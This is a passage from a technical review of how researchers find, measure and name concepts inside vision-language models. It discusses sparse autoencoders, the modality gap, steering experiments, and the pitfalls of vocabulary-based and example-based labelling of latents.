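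They trained the model on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. Less than 1% of its dimensions are active for a typical input. By Papadimitriou and colleagues' modality score, most dimensions respond to both images and text. This was already true after 1% of training, so the dimensions didn't start out separate and merge later. But their meanings did change during training, and one dimension responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling, and finally to David Beckham.

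Sparse CLIP classified images about as accurately as an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison, averaging 75.6% against 75.1% over six standard tests. It did worse on COCO, where its top caption was correct 59.9% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary CLIP. Qin and colleagues suspect this is because Sparse CLIP concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions often mention several things.

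The extra output dimensions add 14% to the image encoder's parameters, which might account for some of the accuracy. They also use so much memory that a 72-fold expansion was the largest that fit on an 80 GB GPU. A larger drawback is that the method requires training a new model. Sparse CLIP shows that a shared set of concepts can support a good dual encoder, but its concepts don't explain the CLIP models that people already use.

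### Failure of alignment or real information?

Whether the two versions of a concept should be rejoined depends on what the modality gap is. On one reading, it is a failure of training, which was supposed to bring images and text together but only partly did so. Lee and colleagues suggest a possible cause, which they don't test. Contrastive training raises the similarity of matching pairs, and a concept that is frequent and strongly present contributes more to that similarity than a rare one. A model with limited data and capacity may therefore align "dog" well and "astrolabe" badly.

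If that is right, the difference between the two baseball directions is an error, and a shared latent discards 21% of each vector without losing any meaning. This favours a dictionary with one direction per concept. But the later steps of a real system use the embeddings with their errors. A dictionary that corrects these errors describes the model its developers wanted, and may not be faithful to the actual model.

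On the other reading, the gap reflects real information present in only one modality. A caption leaves out the photograph's lighting and framing, and its exact wording can't be inferred from the photograph. Dhimoïla and colleagues found image-only latents for poor cropping and text-only latents for patterns in names, along with a few very active latents that behaved like constant offsets. If this reading is right, a good dictionary needs image-only and text-only latents as well as shared ones. A penalty that forces every latent to be shared, or an algorithm that pairs every latent even when it has no real match, would distort the dictionary.

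The deletion experiment only partly supports this second reading. Retrieval between images and captions depends on what the two share, so removing anything else should not harm it, even if what was removed is valuable. A task that uses only images, such as finding photographs with similar lighting, would better test whether the deleted latents carried information.

Image-only information also doesn't fully explain the baseball pair, because baseball has both an image latent and a text latent, and they still point in different directions. Perhaps photographs of baseball nearly always include grass and uniforms, which the image latent's direction partly encodes, while the word "baseball" appears in text about salaries and statistics. The two latents would then represent overlapping concepts, and linking them while keeping both directions would describe CLIP more accurately than merging them.

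## How are concepts found inside models that read images and write text?

Researchers can look for concepts in many different embeddings inside a generative VLM. LLaVA-1.5, for example, divides a photograph into a 24 by 24 grid of patches and turns each patch into an image token. Its language model passes these 576 tokens, along with about a dozen tokens from a typical question, through 32 layers. One photograph therefore produces over 18,000 embeddings.

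The output is also harder to explain. TCAV and CRAFT measure how a concept changes the score for a class, but a sentence has no single score. A model that writes "The dog is asleep on the sofa" generates each word separately, and a concept that affects "asleep" may have no effect on "sofa".

### Starting from a word the model writes

One way to narrow the search is to explain a single word. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) do this with CoX-LMM, a method they present in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*. Their main test model, DePALM, writes captions. It joins a frozen CLIP image encoder to a frozen language model, OPT-6.7B, through a network that compresses each image into 10 tokens. They knew of no earlier work on concept discovery in multimodal models of this size.

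1. Choose a word, such as "dog", and collect images for which the model's caption and the human caption both contain it. COCO supplied 3,693 such images.
2. Run the model on each image up to the point where it is about to write "dog", and record the embedding there. Parekh and colleagues use layer 31, just before the model converts embeddings into words. Each embedding has 4,096 numbers.
3. Stack the embeddings as the rows of $A$ and factorise it into codes $Z$ and a dictionary $D$ of 20 concepts.
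4. Describe each concept with the five images that activate it most and with the words it decodes to.

CRAFT's factorisation doesn't work in the third step because it needs embeddings without negative entries, and a language model's embeddings have many. Parekh and colleagues use semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, which only requires the codes to be non-negative. In the notation used earlier, it minimises

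$$\|A - ZD\|_F^2 + \lambda\|Z\|_1, \qquad Z \geq 0$$

with no concept direction longer than 1. As in CRAFT, an embedding can't contain a negative amount of a concept.

The fourth step works because the concept directions lie in the same space as the embeddings that the model turns into words. The model multiplies each embedding by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Multiplying a concept direction by the same matrix shows which words the concept makes more likely. Parekh and colleagues keep the top 15 tokens and discard fragments and common words like "the". The 20 concepts they found for "dog" include black dogs, brown dogs, puppies, dogs with long hair, dogs running, dogs with cats, and hot dogs.

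The researchers tested the concepts on new images by measuring how well the words of each image's strongest concept fitted the image. They used CLIPScore, which is based on the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and of the words. For dogs, the concept's words averaged 0.61, compared with 0.52 for random words and 0.78 for human captions. Replacing DePALM's CLIP encoder with encoders trained without captions barely changed the score, so the result isn't just due to using CLIP in both the model and the measure.

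However, the factorisation contributes little to these scores. A baseline that used the longest embeddings in $A$ as its dictionary scored 0.55 on dogs, and it beat CoX-LMM on buses by 0.67 to 0.63. K-means did about as well as either. Over 30 further nouns, it averaged 0.637, compared with 0.631 for the new factorisation. On the eight nouns tested individually for significance, the two methods' CLIPScores differed significantly only for "cat", where the new factorisation scored higher, and "cake", where K-means did.

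The new factorisation's main advantage was that its concepts were more varied. On average, two K-means concepts for "dog" shared half of their words, while two CoX-LMM concepts shared 9%. Variety matters because a dictionary of 20 near-identical dog concepts would explain very little, even though it would get a good CLIPScore.

Parekh and colleagues also labelled about 160 test images by hand to check four of the dog concepts. They counted an image for a concept if it activated that concept at more than half of the concept's maximum. The hot dog concept activated only on hot dogs. For the black dog concept, 93% of the images showed black dogs, compared with 76% for brown dogs and 50% for bulldogs. The bulldog concept also responded to stuffed toys.

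CoX-LMM is best seen as early work. It needs a new dictionary for every word, and Parekh and colleagues didn't measure whether the concepts affect what the model writes. They also used only images whose human captions contain the word. This makes the concepts easier to recognise, but it excludes images where the model mentions a dog that isn't there, which are probably the cases that most need explaining. CRAFT, by contrast, deliberately keeps images that the classifier mislabels.

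### Looking in the vision encoder

Researchers can also search for concepts in the image encoder, before the language model processes its output. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on the CLIP image encoder that LLaVA uses. They wanted monosemantic latents, which each respond to only one concept, and needed a way to measure this for thousands of latents.

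Their monosemanticity score measures how much the images that activate a latent resemble each other. They run a large set of images through the SAE and rescale each latent's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A separate vision model, DINOv2, supplies the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ between images $n$ and $m$. If $a_n$ is the latent's rescaled activation on image $n$, the score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by how strongly both images activate the latent:

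$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. Dividing that way would always give a near-zero score to a latent that is inactive on most images. Many of the reported scores are above 0.8, so Pach and colleagues almost certainly used the version above.

As an invented example, suppose a latent has activations of 1.0 and 0.8 on two koalas, 0.1 on a ruler and 0 on everything else. The koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler. The score is

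$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.08 \times 0.1}{0.8 + 0.1 + 0.08} = 0.75$$

If the ruler's activation rose to 0.9, the score would drop to 0.36.

The best single neuron in the encoder scored 0.01 at every layer tested. In SAEs with as many latents as the encoder has neurons, the best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86, and in SAEs 64 times as wide it reached 1.00. Part of this gap comes from how the score is calculated. An ordinary neuron has some value on every image, and rescaling turns even a middling value into a substantial weight, so its score averages over many unrelated pairs of images. A latent that is zero on most images avoids this. A score of 1.00 may only mean that a latent activates on a few nearly identical photographs.

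The best latents scored higher in wider sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but the typical latent improved only until the SAE was four times as wide as the encoder, and got worse after that. Allowing fewer active latents per image also raised the scores, but it reduced the share of variance in the embeddings that the SAE explained, from 75% with 50 active latents to 31% with one.

People mostly agreed with the score. Pach and colleagues showed 71 online participants the 16 top-activating images for each of two latents, side by side, and asked which set of images was more similar and focused on the same thing. The majority answer matched the score for 79% of the 1,000 questions. Agreement was 56% when the two latents' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% when they differed by 0.8 or more. Participants saw only the 16 strongest images for each latent, so the study doesn't show whether the score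 also matches people's judgments of images that activate a latent more weakly.

Pach and colleagues also intervened on LLaVA by inserting an SAE between its image encoder and its language model. For every image token, they computed the SAE's code, set one latent to a chosen value, rebuilt the token from the altered code, and passed it to the language model. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased the value of a latent for pencils, the poem first included attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. When they set a "knife" latent to negative values, LLaVA first misidentified the knives in a photograph of a cutting board as wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, though it still described the strawberries.

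They also ran a larger test, in which LLaVA had to describe an image in exactly one word. For each of 1,000 latents, they gave LLaVA a white image and measured the CLIP similarity between its word and the latent's top-activating images. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names scored 0.185, and correct pairs scored 0.283. On average, steering therefore had a clear but incomplete effect, even though they set each latent to 100 regardless of its normal range.

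These interventions show that a concept found in the vision encoder can change what the language model writes. They don't show how the language model represents the concept, or whether it uses the concept without steering. Answering those questions requires examining the image tokens after they enter the language model.

### Why image latents scatter over unrelated patches

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained SAEs on image and text tokens together, inside the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The image patches that activated a given latent often didn't form an object. A latent that covered a man's hat also covered parts of his black suit, and one for a park bench also activated on the grass. On a picture of a banana, the best latent covered only scattered pieces of the fruit.

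An ordinary SAE is not trained to do better, because it treats each patch as a separate example. If a latent helps to reconstruct dark patches, the reconstruction loss rewards using it on both the hat and the suit. The Top-K rule can also break up an object, because a "banana" latent may rank just within the top 256 on one patch and narrowly miss the cutoff on the next. This is less of a problem in text, where a single token often covers a whole word.

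Liao and colleagues' structured SAE adds information about which patches belong together. It first divides each image into regions. The language model's attention weights show how much each patch draws on every other patch, and the researchers average these weights over all layers to get a distance between patches. They then multiply this by the distance between the patches in the image, raised to the power 0.02. The exponent is so small that, for two patches a tenth of the maximum distance apart, this correction reduces the combined distance by only about 5%. A clustering algorithm then starts with every patch on its own and repeatedly merges the closest groups.

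Two penalties then encourage latents to respect the regions. Let $s_{gj}$ be the square root of the number of patches in region $g$ on which latent $j$ is active. With $G$ regions and $N$ latents, the penalties are

$$L_{\text{exclusive}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\Big(\sum_{g} s_{gj}\Big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\sum_{j} s_{gj}$$

The exclusive penalty discourages a latent from spreading over several regions. If a "hat" latent is active on four patches of one region, its sum is $\sqrt{4} = 2$ and its square is 4. If the four patches lie in four different regions, the sum is $1+1+1+1 = 4$ and its square is 16. The group penalty encourages the patches of a region to share latents, just as Kaushik and colleagues' penalty encourages an image and its caption to share them.

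Liao and colleagues measured each latent's overlap with its best-matching region, meaning the number of patches in both divided by the number in either. The structured SAE raised the average overlap at layer 15 from 0.516 to 0.594. It also used fewer latents per token, between 180 and 215 instead of 256, and still explained over 99% of the variance.

The regions in this test come from the same clustering that the SAE trained on, so the improvement mainly shows that the penalties had their intended effect. Object outlines drawn by people would be a more independent test. The penalties also conflict with each other. In a separate comparison, Liao and colleagues measured how similar the sets of active latents were among patches of the same region. The ordinary SAE scored 0.199. The exclusive penalty alone cut this to 0.080, and using both penalties raised it only to 0.153, so patches of the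 same region still shared fewer latents than in the ordinary SAE.

Liao and colleagues also applied Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score to images and text separately, with SigLIP2 as the judge of similarity. These are the results at layer 15:

| Layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary SAE | Structured SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with best-matching region | 0.516 | 0.594 |
| Latents with a meaning in both images and text | 68% | 40% |
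| – their monosemanticity in images | 0.492 | 0.518 |
| – their monosemanticity in text | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Latents with a meaning in images only | 27% | 58% |
| – their monosemanticity in images | 0.479 | 0.441 |

Liao and colleagues take the ordinary SAE's scores of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text as a sign that visual concepts are inherently harder for SAEs to separate. That may be true, but image similarities and text similarities aren't necessarily on the same scale. The comparison would be more convincing if it included the scores of random images and random texts as baselines.

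The structured SAE improved both scores for latents with a meaning in images and text, even though its penalties apply only to image patches. But it also made many latents image-only, and these were less monosemantic than the ordinary SAE's. Averaged over both kinds of latent, monosemanticity in images rose at layer 5, from 0.507 to 0.538, but fell slightly at layers 10, 15 (from 0.488 to 0.473) and 20. So the method may have done more to separate the two kinds of latent than to make them more monosemantic.

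A latent that responds to both images and text may not mean the same thing in each. Liao and colleagues had a language model compare automatically written summaries of what activates each latent in images and in text. Among layer 15 latents with a meaning in both modalities, the model classified the two summaries as consistent for 32% in the ordinary SAE and 35% in the structured SAE.

### Concepts of concepts

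All of these dictionaries are flat. They list "truck" and "jeep" as separate entries and don't record that both are vehicles. The Matryoshka SAE, the design Pach and colleagues prefer, adds some order by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the embedding on their own, then the first few dozen, and so on. As a result, early latents tend to be general and later ones specific. In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that the specific concepts depend on the general ones, so an error in an early latent affects everything built on it.

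A different problem with stacking a second SAE on the codes of the first is that the second can lose information. Suppose the first SAE activates 6 of 1,000 latents and the second must summarise them with 2 of 100. There are about $10^{15}$ ways to choose the 6 and only 4,950 ways to choose the 2. The strengths of the 2 latents can also carry some information, but Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a large enough dictionary, such a bottleneck can't reconstruct every possible code, provided that small changes in the summary can't cause arbitrarily large changes in the output.

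SAE++ applies a second SAE to the first one's dictionary of concept directions. Each direction is a list of numbers of the same length as an embedding, so an SAE can take it as input. The second SAE minimises the usual SAE loss, with these directions in place of embeddings. If the directions for "truck" and "jeep" activate the same latent in the second SAE, that latent may represent "vehicle". The two SAEs train together, so the second also influences which directions the first learns.

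Zhao and colleagues tested SAE++ on Qwen3-VL, Gemma-3 and LLaVA. They report that it produced more coherent hierarchies than other SAEs, and they could steer the models' output with whole groups of concepts. But because the method groups concepts by how similar their directions are, it will find "vehicle" only if the model's directions for trucks and jeeps share a component.

### When do image tokens become readable as words?

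For many language models, researchers have already trained SAEs on text and labelled their features. If image tokens use the same directions as words, those SAEs could explain what a VLM represents in an image with almost no extra work. Researchers disagree about whether image tokens do use these directions, and from which layer.

Until recently, most evidence suggested that images and text align only in the later layers. In 2025, Venhoff and colleagues passed image tokens through SAEs trained on text. According to later papers, in early layers the SAEs reconstructed the image tokens badly and activated far too many latents. Reconstruction quality and the number of active latents approached their values for ordinary text only toward the end of the network. Parekh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated CoX-LMM at every layer. In early layers, the decoded words matched the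 images no better than random words, and the match improved noticeably only between layers 20 and 25 of 32.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated Venhoff and colleagues' measurements on more models. Image tokens came to resemble text in the final layers of two sizes of Gemma-2 but never did in LLaMA-3.1-8B, so late alignment does not happen in every model.

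In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) argue that text and image representations align from the first layer, not only in later ones. They argue that reconstruction error and sparsity are only proxies, which don't show whether a particular concept has aligned. Decoding embeddings into words isn't a fair test of early layers either, because it uses the unembedding matrix, which the model applies only after its last layer. This objection also applies to the layer comparison in CoX-LMM.

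The proxies could misclassify image tokens. Suppose an image token contains the direction for "dog" and also a lot of detail about fur, lighting and position that no text token has. A text SAE will reconstruct this token badly, because its dictionary has no entries for the detail. The token would count as unaligned even though it contains "dog" in the same form that the language model uses for the word.

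Wybitul and colleagues test one concept at a time by creating an image for it. They get a direction for "Jupiter" at a given layer by subtracting the average embedding of 100 other words from the model's embedding of "Jupiter". Starting with a grey image, they adjust it over 600 steps until the embeddings of its patches point in that direction. To keep the optimisation from producing meaningless noise, they build the image from components at many resolutions and shift it randomly at each step. They then ask a different model, GPT-5, what the image shows. If GPT-5 identifies Jupiter, the direction for the word must have contained information about what Jupiter looks like.

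They did this for over 100 concepts at seven layers of Gemma 3 4B. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and about 70% of the seasons. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer. Some of the images contained written words instead of a picture of the concept, which suggests that the model also links text inside images to its meaning very early.

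These figures depend on telling GPT-5 the category in the question, as in "What animal is in the image?". Without this hint, only the animals were reliably recognisable. With four seasons to choose from, guessing alone would be right about a quarter of the time. The animals are therefore the strongest evidence.

The results also didn't improve steadily with depth. In Gemma 3, recognition collapsed at layers 15 and 20 and recovered only partly after that. InternVL 3 8B, tested only on animals, showed no such collapse. Since a failed image may only mean that the optimisation failed, the method can prove alignment at a layer but can't rule it out.

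An image built by optimisation could still be quite unlike anything the model normally processes. In a smaller experiment that partly addresses this concern, Wybitul and colleagues compared the directions for "apple" and "orange" with 100 real photographs of each fruit. In the early and late layers of Gemma 3, each word's direction was closer to photographs of its own fruit than to those of the other. In the middle layers, both directions were closer to random noise than to either fruit.

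The two sides are probably measuring different things. Wybitul and colleagues show that, from the first layer, an image can share a direction with a word. This could be true even if the rest of the image token looks nothing like text. Their models also have an important difference in training. Kravets and colleagues followed Venhoff and colleagues' set-up, keeping the language model frozen and training only a linear connecting layer. Gemma 3's language model was trained on images as well as text, so its early layers could adapt to images.

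### Reusing a text SAE on images

Reusing an SAE requires more than a shared direction. The SAE has to describe the whole image token with a few of its latents, and if the token contains a lot that never appears in text, the encoder may activate hundreds of irrelevant ones. To test this, Kravets and colleagues took the three most active latents at each layer, looked up their labels in Neuronpedia, a public library of labelled latents, and asked a language model whether at least one label matched something in the picture. The match rate started low in Gemma-2 and improved in later layers, but it stayed low at every layer in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

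Their solution, called VISTA, is to train the connecting layer so that its output suits the text SAE. They add the SAE's reconstruction error on image tokens to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{next word}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M}\|\text{SAE}_l(e_l) - e_l\|_2^2$$

where $e_l$ are the image tokens at layer $l$ and $M$ is the set of layers at which the constraint applies. The vision encoder, the language model and the SAEs all stay frozen.

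With this constraint, image tokens resembled text starting at the first layer in every language model tested, including LLaMA. For Gemma-2-2B with a DINOv2 encoder, the match rate roughly tripled on average. With the constraint, Gemma-2-2B generally did slightly worse on standard tests, but LLaMA-3.1-8B did better on most of them.

How reliably a latent's activation locates an object depends heavily on the vision encoder. Kravets and colleagues checked whether the token that most activated a latent, such as "cat", lay inside the box around the cat. With DINOv2 it did 93% of the time, but with CLIP only 20%. They attribute this to CLIP's training, which rewards a good summary of the whole image and does little to make each patch's token represent that patch's contents. In such a model, a latent that activates on a patch of wall may describe the photograph as a whole rather than the wall.

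They then used the text SAE's directions to change which objects the model described. They subtracted the direction for an object from the patches that contained it, or added the direction for a different object. A language model scored each resulting description from 0 for failure to 2 for a clean edit. On 100 COCO images, VISTA with DINOv2 averaged 1.43 for removing an object and 1.46 for replacing it. The best methods that steered the vision encoder scored 1.06 and 0.99.

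This comparison favours VISTA, because the competing methods used CLIP. With a CLIP encoder, VISTA scored 0.40 and 0.18, slightly below the same model trained without the constraint. But the constraint clearly helped with DINOv2, where the scores without it were 0.22 and 0.06. Good steering seems to require an encoder that preserves location information and tokens that fit the text SAE.

Even successful edits had odd side effects. After the researchers subtracted "cat" from the patch embeddings of a photograph of a cat on a couch, the model described a person sitting there in a white shirt and a red scarf. The subtraction leaves embeddings that no real image would produce, rather than embeddings of an empty couch, and the language model still generates a description from them.

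VISTA also retrains part of the model, so it is not a post-hoc method. Its explanations apply to the retrained model and may be wrong about the original. Someone who wants to explain an existing VLM can try a text SAE in the late layers, which seems reasonable for Gemma-2 and unpromising for LLaMA-3.1-8B. A text SAE comes with labels, but it can name only the visual concepts that its text concepts already cover. The alternative is to train a new SAE on image and text tokens together, as Liao and colleagues did, and then work out what each latent means.

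## How does a concept found without labels get its meaning?

An SAE's latents have numbers but no names. In an SAE that Liao and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, latent 77862 activates on pictures of Big Ben and on captions that mention it. Someone can discover this only by examining the inputs that activate the latent, or by comparing its direction with something that already has a label. Either way, their interpretation depends partly on which images or words are available.

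### Matching directions to words

CLIP makes concepts easy to name because its text encoder places words in the same space as images. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) uses this shared space to name every latent automatically.

1. Train an SAE on the embeddings that CLIP's image encoder produces for CC3M, a large collection of web images.
2. Embed the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP's text encoder.
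3. Give each latent $c$ the word whose embedding is closest to its dictionary direction $p_c$:

$$s_c = \arg\max_{v \in V}\ \cos(p_c,\ T(v))$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary and $T(v)$ is the text embedding of the word $v$. (The printed formula has "arg min", which would pick the least similar word, but it's clear from the text that the most similar word is intended.) The decoder outputs the direction $p_c$ when only latent $c$ is active, so $p_c$ resembles the embedding of an image that contains only one concept.

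Only the ranking of the words matters here, so a constant offset between images and text is little obstacle, just as it doesn't stop CLIP from classifying photographs. Lee and colleagues measured differences between the image and text directions of single concepts. These are more worrying because they could rank a neighbouring word above the correct one.

Rao and colleagues tested the names in a user study. They sampled latents with high, intermediate and low similarity to their assigned words, and showed people the images from three datasets that activated each latent most. People found the SAE's latents more consistent than CLIP's own neurons, and the names generally more accurate. Latents with lower similarity to their assigned words were less consistent, so low similarity is a useful warning, because the method assigns a word even to a direction that matches nothing.

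The names were also good enough to guide changes to a classifier. Rao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the latents to distinguish land birds from water birds, using photographs that showed every bird in its usual habitat. On test images with mixed backgrounds, keeping only the bird-related concepts raised accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, while removing them lowered it to 60.8%.

The results were less favourable on scene photographs that people had labelled with attributes. The overlap between the latents and these labels (the Jaccard index) was 18.3, compared with 22.0 for using each attribute's name to search the images with CLIP, so someone who already knows which concept to look for may not need an SAE to find it.

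Qin and colleagues name each dimension of Sparse CLIP by running 98,619 words through the text encoder and finding which activate it most. This method relies on how the dimension responds to words, not on how close two directions are. It works because most of Sparse CLIP's dimensions respond to both images and text. In an SAE whose latents are split by modality, many image latents would barely respond to any word.

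### What the vocabulary leaves out

In Rao and colleagues' SAE, two latents were named "bridge", though one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each latent got the right name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with a prominent bridge of the corresponding kind. A reader who saw "lisbon" in an explanation would reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the model had recognised the city. Similarly, a latent named "toaster" contributed to classifying one scene as a junkyard, apparently because of a corroded surface.

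SpLiCE, which Bhalla and colleagues introduced in 2024, depends even more on the vocabulary because it skips discovery altogether. As Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, describe it, the method looks for weights $w$ that rebuild an image embedding $x$ from the embeddings of words:

$$\min_w\ \|x - w^{\top}C\|_2^2 + \lambda\|w\|_1$$

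Each row of $C$ is the text embedding of one word. The decomposition is still a product of codes and a dictionary, but the dictionary is fixed in advance. Every entry therefore has a name, but the decomposition can describe an image only with words in the dictionary.

Suppose "dog" has the embedding $(1,\ 0)$, "snow" has $(0,\ 1)$, and a photograph of a husky has $(0.8,\ 0.6)$. The explanation of the photograph is then 0.8 "dog" and 0.6 "snow", ignoring the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes. If we add the word "husky" with the embedding $(0.8,\ 0.6)$, the explanation becomes 1.0 "husky", because this reconstructs the photograph's embedding equally well and the weights add up to 1.0 instead of 1.4. "Snow" has disappeared from the explanation, although the photograph and the model are the same.

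Synonyms can make the choice between words arbitrary. If "couch" and "sofa" had identical embeddings, a weight of 0.6 on either word would be exactly as good as 0.3 on each. Peirone and colleagues found that synonyms also affect simple comparisons between an image and each word, because they raise many similarities at once and make too many concepts seem present. Their method, GRACE, uses a small network to scale down irrelevant concepts.

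They also object that no weighted sum of word embeddings can fully rebuild an image embedding, because of the modality gap. GRACE therefore doesn't require exact reconstruction. It rotates the word embeddings as a group, which preserves their similarities to each other, and trains the rebuilt image embeddings to keep their similarities to one another. This should capture how images relate, but details that no word expresses can still be lost.

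Researchers can sometimes detect that a vocabulary is incomplete. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and expects that getting closer to the North Pole always means getting farther from the South Pole. Diving into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both, which the traveller cannot explain without the concept of depth. The corresponding sign in a model is an unlabelled SAE direction that aligns with two listed concepts that oppose each other. In simulations of this example, comparing directions by their effect on the prediction revealed the missing concept, but comparing them by ordinary geometric similarity did not.

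### Asking a model to describe the images

An ordinary latent inside a generative VLM has no text encoder to match it, so researchers usually collect its top-activating inputs and ask another model what they have in common. Liao and colleagues found that this often fails for images. They hid the patches that didn't activate the latent, and what remained could be small, scattered or mixed with background. When they gave these masked images directly to Qwen3-VL-30B, along with the activating text, it produced a clear summary of the images, the text or both for only 66.4% of latents at layer 5.

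In their substitute, a smaller VLM describes each masked image separately, and a language model then summarises the descriptions. This raised the rate to 98.8%. For the Big Ben latent, the direct method produced "no common characteristic", while the two-stage method produced "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire".

The rate measures whether a latent gets a summary, not whether the summary is right. A language model can usually find some theme in a list of descriptions, and in the second stage it can't check the images. One latent in Liao and colleagues' structured SAE has the summary "pug dog" for its images and "umpire" for its text. The latent may respond to both, or one summary may be wrong, but it counts as identified either way.

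Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, also say that earlier methods often describe visual concepts vaguely or incompletely. They propose a name for each latent and measure its cosine similarity to samples from the dataset. They report improving visual concept quality by up to 45% over existing SAE-based methods.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) add counterexamples in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. They show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate a latent, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't. Half of the counterexamples are random, and the other half are as similar as possible to the activating images. If a latent's strongest images all show dogs on grass, random pictures of kitchens and cars wouldn't show whether it responds to the dogs or the grass. A picture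 of an empty lawn that doesn't activate the latent would show that it doesn't respond to grass alone.

Even with this precaution, De Santis and colleagues consider a name "only a hypothesis" about what the latent does, so they don't use the latents to make predictions. Instead, GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 images per concept by whether they show it, and the researchers train a new layer to predict those labels from the original model's embeddings. A linear classifier then chooses the class from the new layer's output. A model that predicts named concepts and uses them to choose the class is called a concept bottleneck model.

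Training the concept detectors to fit their names makes the names more trustworthy, but it produces a new classifier that only approximates the original. If GPT-4.1 misnamed a latent, the new layer will learn the concept that the wrong name describes, and the explanation won't show what the original latent responded to. GPT-4.1 supplies both the names and the labels, so its mistakes about an unfamiliar kind of image could affect both.

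De Santis and colleagues also limit how many concepts contribute to each prediction. According to daily.dev's summary of MIT's announcement, the limit is five, and the resulting classifiers outperform earlier concept bottleneck models but remain less accurate than uninterpretable ones. Without a limit, many small contributions can outweigh the few concepts that a reader sees, and can carry information about the class that is unrelated to the concepts' names. De Santis and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues in which a concept bottleneck model did about as well when random words replaced its concepts.

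The random-word result also affects how to interpret *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026). The paper uses an SAE to find what CLIP's image encoder can detect. A multimodal model describes the images that most activate each latent, and a language model turns the descriptions into names and discards unsuitable ones. The method then rebuilds each image embedding from the text embeddings of the remaining names, much as SpLiCE does. Its classifier averaged 86.97% over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for one trained on the full embeddings.

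This shows that the names' embeddings preserve nearly all the information needed for classification, but not that the names are correct. Any 768 linearly independent vectors can rebuild any embedding of 768 numbers, whichever words they came from. Sparsity makes this harder but doesn't guarantee correct names. Gong and colleagues' method also replaces each named SAE direction with the embedding of its name, so if a latent were misnamed "toaster", the dictionary would contain the embedding of that word instead of the latent's original direction.

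### Choosing examples to show

An analyst can also leave a latent unnamed and show examples instead. This avoids forcing the latent into a vocabulary, but someone still has to choose the examples.

The usual choice is the images with the highest activation. An alternative, which Achtibat and colleagues developed in 2023, is to choose the images in which the latent was most relevant to the output. A simple measure of relevance multiplies the activation by the gradient:

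$$r_i(x) = z_i(x)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i}$$

where $y$ is the score of the class or word that needs explaining. Suppose a latent responds to round white shapes, and the analyst wants to know how it contributes to the word "clock". A dinner plate might activate it at 10 with a gradient of 0.02, and a clock face at 6 with a gradient of 0.5. The plate comes first by activation, but the clock has a relevance of 3 and the plate only 0.2. Activation shows what the latent detects, and relevance shows when the model uses it to write "clock".

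The two rankings can differ only if the gradient varies from image to image. In Rao and colleagues' linear classifier, the gradient is the same for every image because each latent has a fixed weight for each class, so both methods choose the same images when that weight is positive. In a generative VLM, many nonlinear layers follow the latent and every word has its own score, so the most relevant examples could differ even between two words in the same answer.

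Liao and colleagues rank images by activation multiplied by overlap with a coherent region. In their three examples for a rice latent, the image with the strongest activation is a shelf whose background has a similar colour to rice, and the clearest picture of rice has the weakest activation. Their ranking favours the clear picture, which makes the latent easier to name. But it also hides the latent's strong response to the shelf, a mistake that might matter more to someone debugging the model.

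Top-activating examples can also mislead when the latent makes no obvious mistake. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model. A neuron's top sentences would suggest a simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another. Each dataset covered only a narrow part of English, so the top sentences depended on the dataset as well as the neuron.

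Searching several datasets is a partial remedy. Rao and colleagues show top images from four datasets, and those for their "asleep" latent contain sleeping animals of different species. However, they chose to display latents with a high similarity to their assigned names, so the images for a typical latent are probably less consistent.

Even within one dataset, the top examples are a small sample. If a latent is active on 1% of a million images, a display of 16 shows 0.16% of the images that activate it. The rest may show something broader or quite different. De Santis and colleagues' labelling is similarly biased, because it draws activating images from the top 5% whenever there are enough of them. Sampling from the whole range of activations would represent the latent more accurately, but the images would be more confusing and the latent harder to name.

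### When one latent fits two names

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* defines a concept as a set of data points. The human concept "tiger" is the set of all images of tigers, and a latent's concept is the set of all images that activate it. Naming a latent then means finding a human concept whose set of images matches the latent's.

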